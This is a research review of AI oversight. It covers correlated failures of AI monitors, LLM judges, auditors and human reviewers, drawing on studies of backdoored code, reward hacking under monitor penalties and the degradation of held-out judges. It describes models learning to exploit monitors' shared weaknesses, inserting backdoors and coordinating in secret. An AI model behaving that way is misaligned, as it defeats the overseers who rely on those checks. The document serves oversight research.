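The high figures follow from the simulation's settings. If a faulty reading persuades each reviewer with probability 0.94, at least two of three will approve with probability 0.94³ + 3 × 0.94² × 0.06 = 0.99. Requiring all three to approve reduces unsafe approvals to about 74% when reviewers using the same model share a source, and to 0.1% when they have separate sources. Separate sources also make the fault easier to notice, since the simulated reviewers disagreed in 90.8% of cases, compared with 25.8% when they shared the faulty source. A developer could use such disagreement to trigger a human review.

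Changing the model makes no difference in the simulation because the programmers gave every model much the same chance of being fooled. Real models may differ in how readily they flag a suspicious reading, in which case a mixed panel could help even if its members share the same evidence. Zinner's earlier study used real models to test a related prediction that diversifying the evidence would help more than replacing one endpoint with another. The prediction failed in both rounds of testing, although each replacement changed more than the vendor.

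*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* also specifies a test that could show how real models behave. Each of its 120 tasks has one source of evidence that a fault can corrupt and two reliable sources. The test compares the same four combinations of models and sources. In one task, a monitoring service wrongly reports that a database has no active queries, while network records and the database's own status show some. The paper reports no results from running real models on these tasks.

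## Controlled tests of AI monitors

The simulated reviewers in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* failed together when they shared evidence, and giving them different models made no difference. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) reports a similar result in tests with real models, where monitors relying on the same evidence wrongly approved actions together, whatever model they ran on.

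Other researchers have given every monitor the same evidence and varied only the model, so any independence in the monitors' failures must come from differences between the models. Separate experiments track monitors while a developer trains the model they watch, because that training can weaken several monitors at once.

### Twenty-four monitors and 172 backdoors

Jha studied trusted monitoring, in which a weaker model that the developer trusts scores the work of a stronger, untrusted one, and people audit the work rated most suspicious. The test set contained 1,375 Python solutions to programming problems. In 172 of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had inserted a backdoor that made the program fail on a hidden input but still pass the visible tests. Jha removed all comments from the programs because many comments revealed the backdoor.

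The 24 monitors came from nine lineages and had between 0.36 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each one judged whether a program contained a backdoor, and its suspicion score was the log-odds it gave to "yes". Jha measured skill as the average share of backdoors a monitor caught at false alarm rates from 0 to 10%, since auditors could check only the top of the ranking. Random scores would give 0.05. The monitors' results ranged from 0.028 to 0.803, and size predicted skill poorly. OLMo-2-32B, the largest, scored only 0.166.

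Jha measured agreement between two monitors as the correlation of their scores on backdoored programs only. The correct verdict is the same for every such program, so the scores can correlate only if both monitors score the same backdoors as suspicious and the same ones as harmless. This is a graded version of the correlation between the monitors' misses.

Agreement between monitors rose steeply with skill. The rank correlation between a monitor's skill and its average agreement with the others was 0.84, and this largely held up when checked for noise. Average agreement rose from 0.04 in the least skilled quarter of pairs to 0.29 in the most skilled quarter. Between the most competent monitors of different lineages, it was 0.58. Goel and colleagues also found that better models made more similar mistakes on benchmarks.

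### Separating detectability from error

Some backdoors are easier to spot than others, so Jha split agreement into a part that comes from this and a part that does not. Let sₘ(i) be monitor m's score on backdoor i, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then

sₘ(i) = λₘ·d(i) + eₘ(i)

where d(i) is the detectability of the backdoor, λₘ is how closely the monitor's scores follow it, and eₘ(i) is the monitor's own error. If d is rescaled in the same way and the errors are unrelated to it, the agreement between monitors m and n is

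λₘ·λₙ + cov(eₘ, eₙ)

Jha calls the first term signal and the second error. This split is detrending over cases, with detectability as the shared trend, and it has the same form as the law of total covariance. In the running example, the whole correlation of 0.64 between overseers A and B would be signal.

To estimate d(i), Jha averaged the scores of the 22 monitors outside the pair under study. Signal rose with the pair's skill (rank correlation +0.53), from an average of 0.008 in the least skilled quarter of pairs to 0.219 in the most skilled. Error had almost no correlation with skill (−0.01). Jha concludes that competent monitors agree because they respond to the same real differences between backdoors, while weak monitors disagree because they make different errors.

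To get a residual correlation, the analyst still has to rescale the error part by the variation that remains after removing detectability. This rescaling matters most for skilled monitors, such as those in this example.

| Pair | λ of each monitor | Signal | Error | Agreement | Residual correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skilled | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

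The error component is the same size in both pairs, but it makes up more of what remains of the skilled monitors' scores after the signal is removed. In Jha's data, subtracting average signal from average agreement leaves about 0.03 for the least skilled quarter of pairs and 0.07 for the most skilled. Rescaled, these would be residual correlations of roughly 0.03 and 0.09. These rough figures suggest that skilled monitors may share slightly more error than the flat rank correlation implies.

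The term "signal" sounds more reassuring than it should, because two monitors with a high signal part miss the same hard backdoors. A blind spot shared by all 24 monitors would count as difficulty, as it would in an item-response model.

### Why weak monitors cannot supply the trend

The split works only if the average score of the other monitors measures detectability. Jha checked this by estimating detectability from one half of the pool and measuring signal in the other. Signal still rose with skill in both directions (+0.72 and +0.42). The relationship between error and skill was unstable, positive in one half and negative in the other.

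When Jha estimated detectability from the less skilled half of the monitors, signal decreased as monitor skill increased, instead of rising with it. The scores of near-chance monitors contain little information about which backdoors are detectable, so their average mostly reflects noise and irrelevant features of the code that those monitors respond to. Other weak monitors may respond to the same features, while skilled ones do not.

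Suppose two skilled monitors each have a λ of 0.8 and no errors in common, so their agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and all of it is signal. An analyst uses weak monitors to estimate detectability, and the estimate correlates only 0.3 with the true value. If each skilled monitor correlates with the estimate only because both track true detectability, that correlation is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The analyst would then attribute only 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.06 of the agreement to signal and the remaining 0.58 to shared errors, even though the monitors share none.

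Similarly, an analyst who removes a trend over time using an imprecise measure of capability leaves part of that trend in the data. A developer who adjusts for fault difficulty therefore needs some good monitors in the pool, or a measure of difficulty from another source, to learn much from the residuals.

### What agreement predicts about a panel

Developers who assemble a panel of monitors often look for low average agreement, because they expect monitors that disagree to catch what the others miss. Jha tested this by averaging the two monitors' scores in each of the 276 pairs and calculating the pair's gain, which is the skill of the averaged score minus the skill of the better monitor.

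| Part of agreement | Rank correlation with gain |
|---|---|
| Signal | −0.25 |
| Error | +0.26 |
| Total | +0.05 |

Signal and error predict the gain with opposite signs and almost equal strength, so total agreement, which is their sum, predicts almost none of it. A developer who minimises total agreement reduces two quantities whose associations with the gain nearly cancel.

Jha repeated the analysis on 767 backdoors from six other sets of model outputs, one set per attacking model. Counting the original test twice, once with 22 monitors and once with 24, there were eight evaluations. In seven, signal was negative, error was positive, and the total was closer to zero than either. The exception was GPT-4o's backdoors, where signal was near zero and the total was +0.27. The eight evaluations use largely the same monitors, so they are much weaker confirmation than eight separate pools of monitors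 would be.

The positive sign for error seems odd because shared errors should reduce the benefit of a second monitor. Jha offers no causal explanation, but notes that redundancy within a pair affects the gain. When the pairs were split into quarters by skill, average gain was negative in every quarter, from −0.013 for the least skilled to −0.175 for the most skilled. Two identical monitors have a gain of zero, which is higher than the typical pair's gain in this pool. Pairs with similar errors may therefore have done relatively well because averaging changed little, not because shared errors help.

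Most pairs lost because one member was much weaker than the other. The effect is easiest to see in terms of separation, the number of standard deviations between a monitor's average scores on faults and on harmless cases. For example, suppose a monitor with a separation of 3 has its scores averaged with those of a second monitor whose errors are independent.

- If the second monitor also has a separation of 3, the average has a separation of 3/√(1/2) = 4.2.
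- If the second monitor has a separation of 0, the average has a separation of 1.5/√(1/2) = 2.1, worse than the first monitor alone.
- To break even, the second monitor needs a separation of about 1.2.

Averaging two monitors that each have a separation of 3, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, gives a separation of 3.5. This is better than averaging one of them with a useless monitor whose errors are independent, so a panel chosen only for disagreement can fail badly.

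Jha found this when selecting panels on one set of backdoors and testing them on another. The selection rule rewarded skill and subtracted a penalty for agreement. With no penalty, the chosen panel of three scored 0.723. A moderate penalty left this unchanged, a heavier one lowered it to 0.440, and choosing purely for disagreement lowered it to 0.068, close to chance. Penalising only the error part of the agreement did no better. The best single monitor, which Jha picked by its skill on separate data, scored 0.733.

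These results concern panels that average their scores. If a developer acts whenever any monitor raises a flag, a weak monitor cannot cancel a strong one's flag, though its false flags can still waste auditors' time. Jha's pool also had very few strong monitors, so it provides limited evidence about panels made entirely of strong monitors.

### Lineage, and two monitors that changed the result

If monitors from one lineage share blind spots, they should agree more than monitors from different lineages. With 22 monitors, agreement was higher within lineages by 0.104 (permutation test, p = 0.037), and Jha wrote this up as a real effect. When Jha added two more monitors, the gap fell to 0.064 (p = 0.18).

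| Pool | Same-lineage agreement | Cross-lineage agreement | Gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 monitors | 0.247 | 0.142 | +0.104 | 0.037 |
| 24 monitors | 0.232 | 0.168 | +0.064 | 0.18 |

Jha chose the two additions, OLMo-2-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, before knowing their scores, because the other members of their lineages had scored near chance. Mistral-Small was fairly skilled (0.407). Skilled monitors tend to agree with each other, so adding it raised agreement between lineages, and this rise accounts for nearly two-thirds of the fall in the gap. The earlier result had partly reflected which lineages happened to contain the skilled monitors.

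Jha's first set of monitors, a third version of the pool, showed no lineage effect. It had no model above 13 billion parameters, and its best monitor scored 0.23. This null result also did not hold once Jha added competent monitors.

Lineage may still matter despite the final p-value of 0.18. The gap was positive for all six attacking models, between +0.040 and +0.098, though these results are not independent because the same monitors judged all six. About 87% of the gap was in the error part, where a blind spot specific to one lineage would appear. With only one to six monitors per lineage, the pool was too small to distinguish a modest effect from chance.

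In detection, the more practical test, partners from the same lineage did slightly better, but the difference was again within what chance would produce. Jha calculates that the data could rule out a benefit from mixing lineages of about one extra backdoor caught among 128, but not a smaller one.

### Varied monitors on one base model

In May 2026, Koran and colleagues reported a result more favourable to using varied monitors. According to Jha, who reused their data and scoring method, they built twelve monitors on GPT-4.1-mini with different prompts and fine-tuning. Their best varied set of three gained 2.4 times as much as a uniform set of three, and 94.6% of varied sets of five beat a single call to the larger GPT-4.1, at about the same cost.

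The two studies differ mainly in the baseline they used. Koran and colleagues compared their panels with one fixed monitor, while Jha compared each panel with its own best member. In a separate test of six prompts for one model, Jha's best panel scored 0.226, which was 52% above the basic prompt (0.149) but no better than the best single prompt (0.228). Varied monitors can therefore beat an ordinary monitor, but a developer who has labelled examples of faults may do as well by finding the best prompt or model and using it alone. Both studies also found that choosing monitors only because they disagree produces poor panels.

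### Four judges during one model's training

All of these monitors judged a fixed set of programs. Developers also use monitors during training, and may penalise the model whenever a monitor flags its behaviour. This favours work that the monitor will not flag, whether or not the work is honest. A common safeguard is to check the result with a second, held-out monitor, which plays no part in the reward. This works only if training against the first monitor does not also make the second less effective.

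In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The model could earn full reward without solving the problem by exploiting a loophole in the scoring, a behaviour called reward hacking. An LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, read each answer, and the model lost reward for any answer the judge flagged.

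That judge's accuracy dropped by 43% over three training runs. Wong and colleagues then gave answers from the same runs to three judges from other developers.

| Judge | Role in training | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | Penalised the model | −43% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Held out | −34% | −50% to −19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Held out | −33% | −51% to −14% |
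| GLM 5.1 | Held out | −30% | −48% to −12% |

The held-out judges lost 70% to 79% as much accuracy as the judge that supplied the penalty. A developer who trained against one judge and used another as a check would have had much less protection than the change of vendor suggests. But the intervals are wide and overlap too much to rank the three.

Wong and colleagues conclude that what a model learns under one judge can carry over to other judges, or that the judges share weaknesses. They caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have produced better results. They used the same prompt when comparing the four judges, so some of the shared weakness may come from the prompt rather than the models.

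All four judges performed about equally well on a fixed set of answers, so testing them beforehand would not have shown which would stay accurate during training. When each took a turn supplying the penalty, the more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Reasoning before the verdict helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

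### What it means for a fixed judge to weaken

The four judges stayed the same during training, but the model's answers changed and became harder for all four to judge correctly. In terms of Eckhardt and Lee's theory, training shifted the mix of cases towards inputs on which several judges are likely to fail.

A judge's accuracy can fall simply because the model cheats more often. A judge that catches 70% of cheating answers and clears 95% of honest ones is right 82.5% of the time if half of the answers are cheating. If training raises the share of cheating answers to 95%, the judge's accuracy drops to 71%, although it is as good at catching cheating as before. Every judge with a similar profile would appear to weaken at the same moment, so a simultaneous drop of this kind is little evidence of a shared weakness. Wong and colleagues measured judges' loss of accuracy in training by comparing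 a validation set beforehand with the last 20 steps of a run, so a change in the share of cheating answers could have contributed to the loss.

A fixed threshold can also make a monitor's detection rate fall when the monitor can still tell cheating from honest answers. Suppose a judge gives cheating answers an average suspicion score of 8 and honest ones an average of 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and flags anything above 6. After training, cheating answers average 5 and honest ones still average 2. The judge now catches only 16% of cheating answers, although the separation between the two averages is still 3 standard deviations. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 would catch 93%, with a false alarm rate of 7%. If honest answers had also risen to an average of 5, no threshold would have helped. A developer who sees a held-out monitor's detection rate fall should check the separation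 before abandoning the monitor.

Activation probes, such as OpenAI's activation classifiers, read a model's internal activations, so training the model can change a probe's scores in two ways. The model may write different text, or it may represent the same text differently internally. Only the first change can affect an LLM judge that reads nothing but the text. Wong and colleagues separated the two by running the trained model's text through the original model and comparing the probe's scores on both sets of activations. If a probe and a judge weaken together, this comparison shows whether the change in text could explain both.

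### One change that moved two kinds of monitor

Deliberately changing the monitored model provides better evidence of a common cause than watching two monitors decline together. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a training stage that rewards a model for written reasoning that carries more information about its final output. Their other study tracked this same quantity, called mutual information, over a training run.

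In models whose reasoning was already informative, the extra training made both activation probes and monitors that read the reasoning better at predicting unsafe behaviour, although the two use different signals. In three models with degraded reasoning, the training also restored most or all of the performance that monitors had lost.

This shows that different kinds of monitor can depend on a common property of the model, but a change that weakens one monitor may not weaken the others. For example, training that only shortened the reasoning might not affect a probe, and a change in how the model represents deception might affect the probe without making the reasoning harder to read.

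It is also unclear how many such common properties there are. For *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature. The report covers model behaviour, written reasoning, internal activations, memory and training for honesty as sources of evidence about a model. They conclude that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers intervene. According to AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, this could happen in more than twenty ways. The pressures could compound, and some of the loss could go unnoticed because many of the relevant properties are not routinely measured.

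Such a list has different implications depending on how closely the pathways are linked. Suppose there are twenty, each with a 20% chance of occurring. If they are independent, at least one will almost certainly occur (98.8%), but there is practically no chance that all twenty will. If a single cause drives them all, there is an 80% chance that none occurs and a 20% chance that every source of evidence weakens at once. A system of several monitors would need constant repairs in the first case, but in the second it would lose the advantage of having more than one.

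Taylor's personal list of research priorities includes finding out which monitoring approaches are likely to share failures or to degrade at the same time for the same reasons. The report itself recommends that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, and that these sources be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the ones developers do train against. Finding out whether a given pair of sources meets that condition takes an experiment, though experts can suggest which pairs to examine.

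### Comparison runs

If two monitors both get worse over a training run, the model may have learned to exploit a weakness they share, or the decline may be part of a trend that would have occurred anyway. To help distinguish these explanations, a developer could do four kinds of run that differ only in the reward, and score the model's answers in each with the same held-out monitors.

| Run | Possible reasons for a held-out monitor to get worse |
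|---|---|
| No loophole, no penalty | The model's answers change as it learns the task |
| Loophole, no penalty | As above, and cheating spreads |
| Loophole, penalties from a monitor with random errors | As above, and the model is under pressure not to be flagged |
| Loophole, penalties from a real monitor | As above, and the model learns that monitor's weaknesses |

Wong and colleagues trained models under all four conditions, though mainly to compare how well each prevented cheating. For the third, they simulated a monitor by randomly reversing some of the true labels. Such a monitor is often wrong, but its errors have no pattern for the model to learn. These simulated monitors, with 70% or 90% accuracy, prevented cheating at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher.

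Comparing the conditions shows how much each cause contributes to a judge's loss of accuracy. Suppose a held-out judge starts with 90% accuracy and ends with 80% when there is a loophole and no penalty, 78% when the penalties contain random errors, and 60% when they come from a real monitor. Of the 30 points lost in the last case, ten come from the shared trend and two from the pressure of a penalty. The other 18 come from something the model learned about the real monitor that also works on the held-out judge. If the judge had ended with 62% when there was no penalty, the shared trend would have accounted for 28 of the 30 points.

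The runs need enough cheating to measure how often monitors miss it. A run with no loophole has no cheating to miss, so a developer can only count false alarms or plant faults. An accurate simulated monitor may also leave too little cheating to measure. Wong and colleagues calculate that with 90% accuracy, cheating earned an average reward of about 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, which favours honesty. By the same arithmetic, with 70% accuracy cheating would earn 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65, so those runs should produce more cheating. Comparing the conditions at points where the model cheats equally often would avoid mistaking differences in the amount of cheating for differences in the monitors.

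Repeating each condition with different random seeds allows a second test. Within a single run, two declining monitors will correlate strongly, as any two trending series do. Comparing runs of the same condition shows whether the held-out monitor declines most in the runs where the penalising monitor declines most. A decline common to all the runs cannot produce that pattern. Wong and colleagues used ten runs for most of their experiments and three for the comparison of held-out judges. Even ten is few, since a correlation of 0.6 would then have a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.89.

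We could learn more about the weakness by repeating the test with the two monitors' roles reversed. If training against either monitor makes the other less effective, they probably share weaknesses. If training against the stronger monitor makes the weaker one less effective, but training against the weaker one doesn't affect the stronger, the weaker monitor may have the stronger one's weaknesses as well as others.

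As with monthly miss rates, the developer could not calculate the joint miss rate from each monitor's accuracy alone. If the developer also kept every verdict from each stage of training, it could check whether the monitors' misses overlap more as the model learns.

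## Auditors, human reviewers and oversight in use

In a controlled test, researchers know how many faults there are. A developer monitoring its own AI agents in use doesn't know this, so it may judge one overseer by comparing it with another. The comparison can mislead if both tend to catch the same faults.

### Estimating what two searches missed

OpenAI ran its monitor for five months on tens of millions of internal coding sessions, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them during OpenAI's own attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and no real conversation triggered the most severe level. OpenAI said the monitor had also flagged every interaction that employees reported separately.

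The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, reviewed what developers publish about this kind of monitoring. Its *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* warns that overlap between what monitors flag and what employees report shows little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour.

A method called capture-recapture shows why. Ecologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of a later catch carries a mark. For faults, let overseer A find a number nA, let B find nB, and let m be the number that both find. The estimated total is

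nA × nB / m

The share of the faults B found that A also found, m/nB, estimates A's catch rate on all faults. This works only if A is as likely to catch the faults B finds as those B misses.

Overseers A and B in the running example each find 50 of the 100 faults, and 41 of the faults they find are the same. The estimated total is therefore 50 × 50/41, or about 61. Together they find 59, so the method implies that they miss two faults, when they actually miss 41. If A is instead paired with overseer C, whose strengths are the opposite of A's, the method overestimates the number of missed faults.

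| Pair | Each finds | Both find | Either finds | Estimated total | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 41 | 59 | 61 | 2 | 41 |
| A and C | 50 | 9 | 91 | 278 | 187 | 9 |

The better pair looks far worse, because complementary overseers rarely find the same fault.

Estimating easy and hard faults separately would correct the error in principle. A and B each find 45 easy faults and share 40.5 of them on average, which gives 45 × 45/40.5 = 50. They each find five hard faults and share an average of 0.5, which also gives 50. But about 60% of the time A and B would have no hard fault in common, and the formula would divide by zero.

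If some faults lie in a blind spot instead, separate estimates don't help. In the earlier version of the example where no overseer of this kind ever catches 39 of the faults, the overlap is again 41 and the estimate is again 61, which is the correct number of faults outside the blind spot. The estimate leaves out the other 39 because neither search finds any of them.

OpenAI's comparison is an extreme case. If the monitor flags everything that employees report, m equals the number of employee reports, and the estimated total equals the number of faults the monitor found, so the monitor appears to have missed nothing. Suppose there are 100 obvious faults and 900 subtle ones. Employees report 40 of the obvious faults, and the monitor catches all the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. The monitor has caught all 40 faults that employees reported, but it has missed 810 of the 1,000 faults.

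The monitor's miss rate is also uncertain when there are few reports. If employees had reported only 20 faults and the monitor had flagged them all, it could still miss up to about 14% of faults of the same kind, at the 95% confidence level.

### From a flag to a person who acts

When testers plant the faults, they know how many there are to find. Both OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the harmful actions a misaligned AI might take. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts but not how many reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard flagged transcripts.

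Correlation between stages increases the number of faults that reach a person when every stage must flag them, and reduces it when any single flag is enough. Suppose A passes its flags to B, and only faults that both flag go to a human. If A and B were independent, 25 of the 100 faults would reach the human, but 41 do, because B tends to recognise the faults that A found. If either flag is enough, 59 faults reach the human, compared with 75 if A and B were independent.

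GovAI recommends that developers publish the share of AI output they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. A reader could then multiply the first three figures without assuming independence, because each stage's rate covers only what the previous stage passed on. With 99.9% coverage, 80% of attacks reaching a reviewer and 70% of those escalated, the system would catch 56% of attacks. This estimate assumes that attacks are no more common in unmonitored sessions, and that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, as GovAI separately recommends.

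Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with reviews about 30 minutes later, and that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty summaries a week. An AI monitor can therefore cover most traffic while people read very little.

### People who see the model's answer

A human reviewer who sees a language model's answer before deciding can adopt its mistakes. Reviewers may therefore be less independent of the model than they seem, even though they share no training data or code with it, at least directly.

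*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and could change their answers. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and chose the questions so that its direct answer was correct on exactly three of each person's four.

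People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so adding a human reviewer slightly lowered accuracy.

In the published counts, the model's direct answer was wrong once for each of the 192 people, and people gave the correct answer in 72 of those cases (37.5%). They also rejected about 100 of the model's 576 correct answers. Their errors correlated with the model's at about 0.4, similar to the average Kohli found between AI judges. Most of this correlation probably came from the conversation, since people had done little better than chance before it.

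Only 40 of the 72 corrections, covering about a fifth of the model's errors, came from people scrutinising the model's replies, either by drawing out contradictions or by piecing together the answer. In another 20, the model itself supported the right answer during the conversation. The other 12 came from slips, outside information, prior knowledge or apparent luck.

Recchia and colleagues also tested a remedy by having half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These participants did better on questions the model had got wrong, but their overall accuracy (73%) was not significantly higher than the other half's (69%), and their confidence matched their accuracy less well. Telling people about a possible bonus had no clear effect.

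In a second study, people who checked long GPT-4 answers by researching them online became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. Looking for outside evidence does not make a reviewer independent if the search starts from the model's claim.

In an earlier experiment, Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either did alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. In that case, the benefit of a human reviewer came from knowing things the model did not, and it would shrink as models learn more.

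The participants were not professional reviewers, and the models are several generations old. The experiments show that seeing a model's answer can make a person's errors resemble the model's, but not how strong the effect is among engineers reviewing code.

### Explanations that arrive with the work

Code review may have the same weakness. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a typical AI company whose coding agents change its software. It draws on public documents and uses methods from aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry. One of these, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is used to look for accidents that could happen when every part of a system works acceptably but several only barely do.

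Carlucci and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent submits its code with an explanation, and the reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code. They argue that the reviewer then tends to confirm the agent's stated intention instead of judging the code independently. They expect this to affect careful reviewers as well as hurried ones.

The decision to accept the code appears to draw on the developer's approval, the agent's work, the company's rules and the monitor's risk score. But the developer may have relied on the same explanation, and the monitor's score may arrive after the reviewer has decided. The four sources may therefore provide much less independent information than they appear to.

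An AI auditor can respond to an explanation in a similar way. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a small experiment in which one AI system defended a decision that the evidence did not quite support, and another audited it. The 150 cases covered purchasing, access permissions and the disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In about one case in eight, the auditor objected at first but changed its verdict to compliant, sometimes with caveats, after receiving an explanation that contained no new evidence. A reminder to stay independent lowered this rate to 4%.

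Auditors gave no false verdicts of compliance in the 25 cases where the audited system could not reply. The comparison is suggestive at best, since a true rate of 12% would produce no such verdicts in 25 cases about 4% of the time. But an organisation could easily remove the cause by recording each auditor's verdict before showing it the explanation, and by requiring new evidence, or a stated reason for dropping the objection, before the auditor changes its verdict.

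### Controls that loosen together

Carlucci and colleagues also describe how several controls could weaken at once over months. For example, a safety team removes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, managers grant exceptions to access limits, and the number of code changes grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each step may be reasonable, but pressure to work faster and fatigue from handling alerts push them all toward weaker controls.

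Suppose three controls each miss 10% of faults at the start of a year and 20% at the end, and fail independently of one another on any given day. Each control's miss rate doubles, but the rate at which all three miss the same fault rises eightfold, from 0.1% to 0.8%. An analyst who removed this shared trend over time before calculating a correlation would remove the effect that Carlucci and colleagues warn about.

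Two of their other scenarios involve changes in the agent. When a company switches to a new model, its monitor is still calibrated to the old one, so the monitor can suddenly be mismatched to the agent. And as the agent writes more of the company's tests and documentation, its habits become part of what reviewers consider normal. A systematic mistake could then appear in both the code and the test that should catch it.

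Carlucci and colleagues worked from descriptions of how oversight should operate, not from measurements, and used an AI model to help suggest candidate scenarios. They acknowledge that only operational data could confirm whether the scenarios occur. Their method also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls.

They recommend that companies regularly report figures such as the delay between an alert and an intervention, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of access exceptions. The public would see summaries, and a designated auditor would see the full data in confidence.

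### Grading an auditor's independence

Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not, based on money and relationships. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading independence from 0 to 3 on three scales, because an auditor with no financial conflict can still run on the same AI model as the system it audits, or rely on records that the system's operator can rewrite.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor and the audited system share | Who could alter the evidence undetected |
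|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited agent or its operators | Model, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or the provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing records before anyone commits to them |
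| 3 | A body that a third party appoints and pays | No component that learned from data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware behind the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three because, Ghanem and Al-Bander reason, someone seeking an undeserved clean report needs to defeat the audit in only one way. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator gets 0 overall if it runs the audited company's model on the agent's own account of events. If a company won't disclose which model it uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1.

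Each scale has a different kind of evidence behind it. The claim that auditors are influenced by those who pay them has a long history outside AI. Strange Loop Canon cites a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where environmental auditors produced less reliable reports when the firms they inspected chose and paid them. The scale for shared components applies the beta factor from safety engineering to auditors and the systems they check. The evidence grades are based on what each technical protection can detect.

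Authentic records can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 because its software might have read only part of them. A digital signature on a truncated record proves nobody has altered the record, but the record is evidence only about the part the software read. Two auditors with different models would both miss a fault in the unread part. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore require each important record to show whether the observation finished, what it covered and what it left out.

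Their scale also distinguishes between ways of using people. A person who repeats a check shares no AI component with the audited system, although both may find the same cases hard. The experiments by Recchia and colleagues suggest that a person who only reads the system's answer and decides whether it sounds right may be much less independent.

### Where the 5.9% comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an ordinary internal audit would find and report only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. In this audit, an internal team works from the provider's logs and uses a second agent from the same model family as the audited agent. The calculation has four steps and starts from assumed values.

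1. The audited agent and the auditing agent each miss 10% of faults, and 90% of each one's misses come from causes they share. The common causes therefore account for misses on 9% of all faults.
2. To reach 10% overall, each must independently miss about 1.1% of the other 91%. Both miss a fault with probability 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.011² = 0.0901.
3. Of the faults that the audited agent missed, the auditor therefore also misses 0.0901/0.10 = 90.1%, and catches 9.9%.
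4. The internal team reports a caught fault with probability 0.6, which gives 0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9%.

Only steps 2 and 3 follow from the model. Nobody measured the 90% share of common causes or the 0.6 reporting probability. When Ghanem and Al-Bander varied the share from 80% to 95% and the probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the result ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%. The result leaves out anything the human team would find by its own testing, so it is not a detection rate for real internal audits.

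They made the same calculation for other arrangements and for four types of fault: a hidden instruction that suppresses a warning, a duplicate invoice, a rewritten log and secret coordination between the agents. An arrangement's worst case is the type of fault it is least likely to find.

| Audit | Grades (control, components, evidence) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | 1, 0, 1 | 3.0% | 0% |
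| External firm, same model family, tamper-evident records | 2, 0, 2 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, no shared learned component, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Regulator's auditor, no shared learned component, provider's logs | 3, 3, 1 | 46.5% | 0% |
| External firm, no shared learned component, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 83.7% | 77.3% |

Attested records come from hardware that can prove which program produced them.

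The zeros come from the model's rule that auditors can never find rewritten logs or secret coordination unless the records are tamper-evident. They don't depend on the 90% or the 0.6. The rule is plausible when a rewritten log is the only evidence, but a real auditor might find another trace, such as a supplier's copy of an invoice.

The comparison between the external firm with the same model family (8.9%) and the internal team with different components (51.6%) depends on assumed values. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that only 5% of misses come from common causes when the auditor shares no learned component, a figure from the upper end of what engineers expect for diverse electronic safety systems. Under a less favourable assumption for two of the fault types, the internal team's figure drops from 51.6% to 30.6%. The internal team keeps its advantage, but it shrinks from roughly six times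 to three and a half.

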